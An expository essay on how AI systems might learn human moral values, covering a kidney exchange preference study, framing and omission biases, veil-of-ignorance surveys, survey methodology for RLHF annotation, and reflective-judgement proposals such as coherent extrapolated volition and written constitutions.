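Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets them swap donors with other patients, and an algorithm decides who swaps with whom. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to decide whom the algorithm should favour when it has a choice:

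1. They asked 100 people to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy should take into account and four that it should not. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health-related behaviour had 53 and 5, and general health had 44 and 9.
2. From these three characteristics they built eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.
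3. They gave each patient a score, p, so that the chance of choosing patient i over patient j was as close as possible to p_i / (p_i + p_j). This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with β set to 1 and the logarithm of p as the reward.
4. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It uses the scores only to choose between solutions that help equally many patients.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
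|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. But with the scores, patients of the top-ranked type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked type. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. When Freedman and colleagues substituted nearly equal scores in the same order, the results hardly changed. A bias in the survey would therefore matter only if it changed the order.

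Bias could easily have reversed the ranking in two places. A 30-year-old heavy drinker ranks just above a 70-year-old light drinker, both when neither has had cancer and when both have. In each case, the scores imply that about 60% of people would choose the younger patient. If something about the survey led more than 10 in every 100 people to choose the younger patient when they would otherwise have chosen the older one, the order is wrong.

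The first survey gave age as an example of a characteristic, which probably increased the number of people who mentioned it. This probably didn't affect which characteristics were selected, because the fourth most popular, having dependents, had only 18 mentions in favour. A bigger problem is that people answering open questions name only what comes to mind. Freedman and colleagues suspect that more people would have approved of considering criminal records if the survey had asked about them directly. They offer the method as a proof of concept and don't recommend using these scores for real patients.

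### Comparing cases side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people's preferences can reverse when they see two options together instead of separately. In his best-known example, people who saw only one of two music dictionaries valued the one in perfect condition more highly than the one with more entries but a torn cover. People who saw both preferred the one with more entries. The number of entries is hard to judge without another number to compare it with, but a torn cover is obviously bad. Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found a similar reversal in hiring. People who assessed one candidate at a time relied on gender stereotypes, while those who compared candidates relied on past performance.

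Comparison also reduces outcome bias, as Kneer and Machery found when people judged the lucky and the unlucky mother together. It doesn't seem to reduce omission bias. That bias was no weaker in the original tennis experiment, where people saw both endings, than in the replication, where they saw one. This may be because comparison draws attention to the difference between the cases, and people then discount the difference if they think it shouldn't matter. Most people think luck shouldn't matter, but many think acting is worse than staying silent.

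Comparison can also hide a bias. The students who judged both Tyrone and Chip mostly gave matching answers, but those answers still depended on which name they read first. Researchers can detect this by randomising the order and analysing each person's first answer separately.

In the kidney survey, people already compared patients side by side. Because the patients differed in only three ways, the comparison made heavy drinking stand out. Asking another group to rate each patient without a comparison would show whether drinking then counts for less.

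### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Researchers can turn this into a survey question. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, they can ask people to imagine an equal chance of being any of the six people at risk. Pushing the man then raises their chance of survival from one in six to five in six.

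Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, had people reason from behind a veil of ignorance before answering an ordinary moral question. These participants then made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that participants had merely practised reasoning about probabilities or taking another person's perspective.

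A more utilitarian answer isn't necessarily less biased. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several were no more impartial on questions about giving up something of their own to help others. So the results for the philosophical dilemma show that the veil changes people's answers, but not that it corrects an error.

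Better evidence comes from a study of who should get scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but they supported it when asked this question. The result appeared in an experiment with 414 people and again in a replication with 1,276. A preference that depends on the respondent's own age may well be a bias, and the veil-of-ignorance question eliminated it.

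The main objection is that the question favours one moral theory. Someone who wants to survive and has an equal chance of being anyone will choose whatever saves the most people. How the others die makes no difference to those odds, so the question gives people no reason to consider whether anyone has a right not to be pushed. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. A critic can reply that the answers favour consequentialism because the question was framed in consequentialist terms.

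The objection is strong for dilemmas about numbers of deaths, but people behind a veil don't always choose the largest total. Rawls thought the veil would protect the worst off, and *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that philosophers disagree about which rules for allocating health care people would choose behind it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, built around a tree-harvesting game. Players chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off player or maximise the group's harvest. Those who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than those who did. People's choices behind the veil therefore seem to depend on what is at stake and which options the researchers offer.

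In the kidney survey, a veil of ignorance could offset self-interest among the participants, whose average age was 37. But it would also encourage them to count years of life, since anyone who might be either patient has more to gain from a rule that favours the 30-year-old. People who regard this as age discrimination would object that framing the question this way settles the issue against them.

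### Borrowing from survey research

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly a survey and should meet survey standards. It finds that developers often fail to define whose opinions they want or to check that a question measures what they intend. Developers also tell annotators in advance what counts as a good answer, then filter out or merge disagreements. The resulting data reflect the developer's instructions as well as the annotators' preferences. The evidence comes largely from OpenAI's public documents, so it shows weaknesses but not how much improving the surveys would reduce bias.

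According to *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024), survey respondents answer many different questions and then finish, while annotators usually judge similar items repeatedly until they choose to stop. This gives fatigue and habit more chance to affect the answers, but also makes it easy to slip in a repeated item.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks. Repeating items in later sessions helps identify people who have no stable preference, and rewording items shows which answers depend on the phrasing. Randomising the order shows whether position affects the answers. Asking several questions about the same value can reveal that annotators understand a word such as "helpful" differently. Repeating only a small subset of items can be informative. Screening people in advance is less promising, because demographic, political and psychological traits predicted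 almost none of the inconsistency.

Of these checks, only random order removes a bias by itself. Freedman and colleagues swapped the positions of the two patients for half of their participants, so a preference for whichever patient came first would cancel out. Averaging over two wordings is less reliable. In the disease problem, support for the safe programme averages 47% across the two wordings, but we have no reason to think that 47% would choose it if wording had no influence. The gap between the wordings is still a reason for a developer not to trust either majority.

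A "no opinion" option is another standard tool. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The kidney survey forced a choice in every pair, so people who saw no moral difference between two patients still helped to rank them. But people may choose "no opinion" because they don't care or because they find both patients' claims compelling. Developers should ask which, since the second reason is evidence about their values.

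### Teaching annotators to answer as the learner assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's preferences match the model a learner uses to interpret them. They taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game, then asked them to compare short sections of two routes. One model assumes that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Another assumes that they prefer the one with fewer bad decisions. Their predictions can differ. For example, the first model predicts that people prefer winning a lottery to losing it, while the second predicts no preference because buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

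Displaying the relevant number beside each route or training people to calculate it moved their choices towards the intended model. These effects were reliable for both models, although the training experiment had only ten people in each group. Rewording the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small shift towards counting points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote a third model moved people towards judging decisions instead.

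Answers that fit the model better usually helped the learner infer the true scoring rules, but the learner did worse with answers from people trained to count points than with answers from untrained people. Training was also tiring. When people had to apply what they had learned to a new game, those trained to count points still did so, but training in the harder calculation had no reliable effect on choices.

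The researchers say that their methods change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same scoring rules and the researchers could check the learner's inferences against them. There is no such check for moral judgements. If a developer trained annotators to consider only how many people die, the data would no longer show omission bias or any sincere conviction that killing is worse than letting die. The developer couldn't tell from the new data which of the two had been there before.

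Training annotators to follow a rule is easier to defend when they already accept it. Most people say that luck shouldn't affect how wrong an action is, so a developer could train annotators to judge a physician's decision by what the physician knew before the operation. Rewording the question alone probably wouldn't be enough, because participants in the bypass experiment were already rating the physician's decision, and the patient's death still affected their ratings.

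### Asking people to explain and discuss

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Two of the three choices the participants discussed came from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that people often changed their answers to those two. While explaining their views, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a characteristic mattered. One had said that a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, then decided it was a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of some of their judgements.

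Half of the participants also used rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some ignored small differences, and some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger of dying became serious. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose such a person gives a patient 10 points for having dependents, and the learner sees equal numbers of patients with zero, one and two. The best-fitting straight line gives 5 points for each dependent, which is half the correct value for the first and 5 points too many for the second.

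The interviews showed that one characteristic can stand for several moral reasons. Some participants considered past drinking because it might predict how well a patient would look after a new kidney, while others thought people should bear responsibility for their choices. The kidney survey combined these reasons in a single description of how much a patient drank. Asking separately about future care and past responsibility would show which reason keeps the 70-year-old light drinker so close to the 30-year-old heavy drinker. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise found tensions in people's written comments about chatbots that are missed when people only choose between two replies.

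Some participants identified their own biases. For instance, they worried that they valued dependents because they were parents, and hoped that an AI system would be more objective. This is useful evidence because they came close to disowning an influence on their judgement. But Keswani and colleagues didn't test whether interviews reduce any bias, and the choice blindness experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. A change of mind during an interview may be an improvement, or a response to whichever reason came up.

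Keswani and colleagues suggest combining interviews with citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue and look for agreement. Discussion can supply facts and arguments that individuals lack, but it can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. It also makes people's errors less independent, so averaging their answers removes less noise. There seems to be no direct test of whether citizens' assemblies reduce omission bias or framing effects.

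Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on these rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and performed about as well on other tests. The comparison measured bias in how the models treated social groups, not in the participants' moral judgements. The participants also voted individually, so the result provides little evidence about deliberation.

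### If every question is a frame

The strongest reason to doubt all these methods is that none of them is neutral. A veil of ignorance, a comparison and an interviewer's request for reasons each frame the question in their own way. People who build recommendation systems for social media face the same problem. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that, according to several of them, "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. If each method gives a different result, the designer who picks the question also seems to pick which values are attributed to the public.

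This is partly true, and no survey technique can avoid it. But some differences between questions are easier to justify than others. Liking a post and thinking it good for the world are different judgements, so the designer should decide which one the system needs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from annotators who have authority. If they are supplying evidence about what users enjoy, it is appropriate to ask whether they like the post. If they have authority to decide what a platform should promote, asking whether the post is good for the world is closer to the decision they are making. No such reason could justify preferring "200 saved" or "400 die" over the other, because both describe the same outcome.

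A designer can also ask about the same choice in several defensible ways and record which question produced each answer. If the verdict stays the same across all versions, it doesn't depend on any one frame, though a bias common to every version could still have produced it. If the verdict changes, the learner should treat the issue as unsettled instead of averaging the answers into a precise score.

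The kidney exchange could do this with little downside. Suppose the 30-year-old heavy drinker ranks higher in side-by-side comparisons, but the 70-year-old light drinker ranks higher when people rate each patient separately. The designer could give both patients the same score and choose between them by lottery. The algorithm would still arrange as many transplants as possible, because it uses the scores only to break ties.

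## Should a learner aim at what people would judge after reflection?

One proposal is that a learner should predict what people would judge if they were informed, consistent and free of bias, and aim at that instead of at what they say now. Developers could then discard people's errors without substituting their own values, as long as the corrected judgement is still the person's own. This approach works well for factual mistakes, because researchers can give people the facts and see whether their answers change. It doesn't settle disputes like the one over acts and omissions, since people can reflect carefully and still reach different conclusions.

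### Five versions of the proposal

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls looked for moral principles by first deciding which judges to trust and which of their judgements to count. The judges he called competent had to be at least normally intelligent, know the relevant facts, look for reasons on both sides and be able to imagine what other people's interests mean to those people. He counted a judgement only if the judge had nothing to gain or fear from it, felt certain of it and hadn't reached it by deliberately applying a principle. The case also had to involve a real conflict of interests, and competent judges had to agree about similar cases.

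Filtering training data by these conditions would remove a great deal, including imaginary trolley dilemmas and the kidney choices that people disagree about. Omission bias would remain wherever competent judges share it.

Rawls later developed the idea into reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgements, looks for principles that explain them, and revises one or the other when they conflict. In the narrow version, fitting the judgements to principles changes them only slightly. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also weighs rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may abandon firm convictions.

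Roderick Firth (1952) imagined an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent. On his account, an act is wrong if any such observer would disapprove of it. Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to desires. He counted a desire as rational if it survives what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without any moral persuasion. A parent's horror of killing a child with a vaccine might well survive this process, in which case Brandt's test would not treat it as a mistake.

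In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should begin by acting on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him.

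Most cases need a longer extrapolation, and Yudkowsky describes three ways it can become unreliable. Spread is uncertainty about what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If spread and muddle grow too large, the system must not guess and should instead leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

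The book *Moral AI* (Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2024) proposes a more modest aim, which is for a computer to predict the judgements people would make without ignorance, confusion or partiality. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has minutes to decide which patient gets a kidney. A system trained on hundreds of the surgeon's earlier choices would predict what the surgeon would say when rested, informed and unbiased.

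| Proposal | What it corrects | Who does the correcting | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | Judgements and principles that conflict | The person | When judgements and principles agree, which may never happen |
| Ideal observer | Ignorance, partiality, strong emotion, inconsistency | Nobody, since the observer is imaginary and starts out perfect | There is no process to stop |
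| Cognitive psychotherapy | Desires that depend on ignoring facts | The person | When further exposure to the facts changes nothing |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Ignorance, hasty thinking, traits people wish they didn't have | An AI system that models everyone | When people's extrapolated wishes agree, or become too chaotic to predict |
| Predicted corrected judgement | Ignorance, confusion, partiality | Researchers and an algorithm | When the system has made its prediction, after which the person decides |

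### A refusal to vaccinate

Suppose a flu kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill 5 in 10,000. A mother knows both figures and judges that it would be wrong to vaccinate her daughter. She could take this judgement through reflective equilibrium as follows:

1. She checks that the judgement is a considered one. She is calm, she understands the numbers, and she would give the same advice to a stranger.
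2. She looks for a principle that explains it, and settles on "never expose a child to a risk of death, even to remove a larger one".
3. She tests the principle on other cases. If her daughter had an illness that killed 10 in 10,000 patients, she would agree to an operation that killed 5 in 10,000. Her principle forbids the operation, so she has to revise something.
4. She considers arguments and other cases until her principles and judgements fit together.

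The fourth step can end in at least three ways.

| Principle she settles on | Distinction between acts and omissions | Does she vaccinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever leads to the fewest deaths | Dropped | Yes |
| Never harm one person for the benefit of others | Kept | Yes, because the vaccine lowers her daughter's own risk |
| Never endanger a healthy child to prevent an illness she may not get | Kept | No, although she still accepts the operation |

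Each ending has a drawback. The first principle also favours pushing the man off the footbridge, so she must accept that or add an exception. Under the third, she would have to turn down any preventive medicine with a small risk of death, however dangerous the disease.

Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method further, required a background theory to have some support besides the judgements it is meant to defend. This rules out some of the easier ways for the mother to defend her refusal of the vaccine. Her belief that healthy children have a special claim to be left alone adds nothing to her case if she holds it only because she dislikes the vaccine, but it does strengthen her case if she also relies on it when she thinks about medical experiments on healthy children.

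A learner trying to predict her reflective judgement would therefore need to know which cases she would consider, and perhaps in what order. She might conclude that only the total risk matters if she thought of the operation first, but that the distinction is important if she started with the footbridge. Philosophers have practised this kind of reasoning for years, and the order of cases still affects their verdicts.

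### Would an idealised judge have a single view?

Three philosophers have argued that even perfect information wouldn't produce one authoritative answer. David Velleman objected to Brandt's requirement that people picture the facts vividly, because the same fact can be pictured in many ways, and some move people more than others. The mother could look at a chart of death rates, a film of a child dying of flu or a film of a child dying from the vaccine. All three are accurate, and none is neutral. Velleman is in effect arguing that framing persists even when people know everything, because they must still represent what they know in some form.

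Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable to define a person's good as what they would prefer if fully informed. Some things are hard to understand without living through them, and living one kind of life changes how a person experiences the next. Someone who has tried every career can't know what it is like to devote themselves to one and never wonder about the others. A person might also reach different verdicts at different stages of becoming informed, with no obvious reason to trust the last one.

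Connie Rosati questions the authority of a fully informed self. If learning everything would turn the mother into a very different person, it isn't clear why that person's opinion should count as hers. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses the underlying thought that the standards for evaluating someone's life must not be completely alien to their own. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a random pattern in a simulation will eventually die out. Educating the hunter-gatherer until he became the computer scientist would probably create new wants rather than reveal existing ones.

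Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids some absurd results by asking what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want, instead of what it would want for itself. A woman who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map, but she would want her ordinary self to carry one. The informed self may still have priorities that the ordinary self doesn't share.

These objections are strongest against proposals that require complete knowledge. Telling a parent two death rates doesn't turn her into someone else. Yudkowsky's idea of distance separates short extrapolations, which the person would readily accept after an explanation, from long ones, which she would find incomprehensible. Correcting a false belief about a vaccine is usually a short extrapolation. Persuading someone to give up the distinction between acts and omissions is at least a medium one, and may lead her to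 a view she would never have reached without the persuader.

### What can researchers measure?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't need anyone to become an ideal observer. They propose to estimate how much each source of error affects people's answers, then predict the answers without it:

- To measure ignorance, researchers give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change.
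- To look for confusion, they describe patients by three, six or nine features. If a participant gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, confusion may be the reason, although the feature may also matter more in that context.
- To reduce partiality, they leave out features such as race, then check whether other details, such as a postcode, still give one group an advantage.
- To correct for order and wording, they predict what people would say after seeing both versions.

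Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg took the first idea from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They cite a 1976 study that supported him. They present their own plan as a rough outline, much of which they had not yet tested.

To see how the method would treat the vaccine, suppose researchers find that a parent's log-odds of refusing it are −1.4, plus 0.7 if the parent hasn't heard the death rates, plus 0.9 for a preference for inaction, which they measured with paired frames.

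| What the researchers remove | Log-odds of refusing | Predicted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 55% |
| Ignorance | −0.5 | 38% |
| Ignorance and the pull towards inaction | −1.4 | 20% |

The researchers could check the 38% by telling a new group of parents the death rates. They can't check the 20% in a similar way, because nobody can switch off a parent's preference for inaction and ask again. Deciding which numbers to remove still requires a normative assumption.

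Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would let the public decide which factors should count. In their team's early surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so the system would ignore them. This approach probably wouldn't remove omission bias, since many people defend the distinction between causing harm and allowing it when asked.

### Does reflection change people's minds?

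Predicting reflective judgements also requires evidence of what reflection does, and there is little of it. Rehren and Blunden examined the claim that moral progress happens because people notice that they treat similar cases differently and correct themselves. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who developed this account most fully, wrote that there is plenty of evidence for such changes of mind. Rehren and Blunden found that Kumar and Campbell cited only three papers, all on order effects in trolley problems. None of the three tested whether participants were trying to be consistent.

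Small changes could add up if people reflected often and the changes lasted. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that tested this by following people over time. They also cite research in which contact between groups seems to reduce prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more sympathetic, and less by teaching them facts about each other. If moral views usually change in this way, a learner that models reflection as reasoning from facts would predict the wrong changes.

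Rehren and Blunden claim only that nobody knows whether reasoning is powerless, not that it is. They are also writing about change across whole societies, where causes are much harder to separate than in an experiment. In Baron's experiment, the argument from the Golden Rule largely removed the bias against vaccination, so a good argument can change people's answers at least for a while. But a learner trained on that experiment would learn how people answer after hearing one argument, and a different argument might lead them to different answers.

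### Who may correct whom?

Overriding people's judgements for their own good is paternalistic, and calling the result "what you would have wanted" doesn't change that. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they hold people to their own standards. Almost everyone criticises other people's moral judgements as ignorant or prejudiced, so it is fair to criticise theirs for the same faults. This reply is convincing when applied to a surgeon who thinks race is irrelevant but keeps favouring patients of one race. It is much weaker when applied to someone who knows all the facts and still believes killing is worse than letting die.

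Yudkowsky argues that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in one another's lives. He doesn't apply the same limit to a superintelligent system, which he thinks would not help Fred by warning him about a fatal wish and then granting it. This exemption depends on the system being far better than people at extrapolating wishes. Several chatbots have a stronger omission bias than people do, so Yudkowsky's concern about bad extrapolation applies to them as well.

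He also considers a safeguard he calls the Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. But real moral progress might look terrible to the judge. Most Americans in 1800, including many who opposed slavery, would have been appalled by marriages between black and white people. A judge today could likewise reject an improvement as easily as a disaster.

Systems that only give advice avoid most of this problem. In the kidney example, the surgeon makes the decision, and a prediction that differs from it is a reason to reconsider or consult colleagues. *The artificial moral advisor* proposes a similar system, modelled on Firth's observer but reasoning from the user's own principles, and argues that it would strengthen people's moral autonomy.

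Advice can still create the judgement it is meant to predict. Chan, Doyle and colleagues, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had participants answer 14 questions, then gave them a random assessment of their moral outlook, presented as coming from an AI system. Participants told they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour kidney patients with longer life expectancies. So if a surgeon is shown a prediction of their own considered view and comes to agree with it, that is poor evidence that the prediction was right. A better test would be to record the prediction, keep it from the surgeon, and compare it with what the surgeon decides after a night's sleep.

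In the vaccine case, the mother is deciding for her daughter, who bears the risk. Overruling the mother would be for the daughter's benefit, so it would not be paternalism towards the mother. The dispute is then over who has authority to decide for a child, and knowing what the mother would think after reflection doesn't settle that.

### Written principles as an alternative

Developers could avoid predicting anyone's reflection by writing down principles and training a system to follow them. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson argue for this in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). Because of the gap between "is" and "ought", their hybrid approach takes ethical principles from philosophical argument instead of observation. Each principle turns a proposed action into a factual claim that must be checked against data, and the action is permissible only if the claim is true.

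One of their principles is, roughly, that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a father refuses a vaccine for his son because other children's vaccinations already protect him. His reason satisfies the principle only if that protection would last when every parent with the same reason refused. Epidemiologists can check this, and for a very contagious disease the protection would not last. The verdict doesn't depend on how many annotators sympathise with the father, so their omission bias can't affect it. The principle is less useful for judging the mother's refusal, because her reason would still make sense if everyone shared it.

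Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that developers can find principles that are both precise and acceptable. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The law treats acts and omissions alike, so a robot deciding whether to give a vaccine that kills some children and saves others would break it either way. More flexible lists, such as the four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), allow one principle to override another but leave the system to work out when.

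Yudkowsky objects that short lists omit too much. He imagines that human psychology contains hundreds of drives and that programmers copy only ten of them into a system. The system would then disregard the rest, and might keep people safe while restricting their freedom. A fixed list also can't be corrected if it turns out to be wrong. He is criticizing rules for an all-powerful system that nobody can revise, so his objection applies less to a document that a company can rewrite.

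Learned judgements and written principles are also less independent than they seem. Rawls excluded judgements that people reach by consciously applying a principle, because they can't be used to test that principle. Developers who give annotators written guidelines and then cite the annotators' answers as support for the guidelines are using the circular reasoning he wanted to avoid. To test the guidelines, they would need some answers from people who had never seen them.

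Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models combines principles with something like reflective equilibrium. Anthropic wants Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, and hopes that Claude's ethics will not be limited by the mistakes of the company or of the present time. But it also wants Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and to treat a serious conflict with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec leave more of the reflection to the user, since models are supposed to present the strongest arguments for each position on moral questions.

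Anthropic's default is a sensible precaution while nobody can check a model's moral reasoning, but it treats a widely shared bias the same as a widely shared value. Even if a model concluded that omission bias causes deaths, Anthropic would still expect it to behave much like people who have the bias. Under OpenAI's approach, the model would give the mother the best case for the vaccine and the best case against it, but it would still have to present one of them first.
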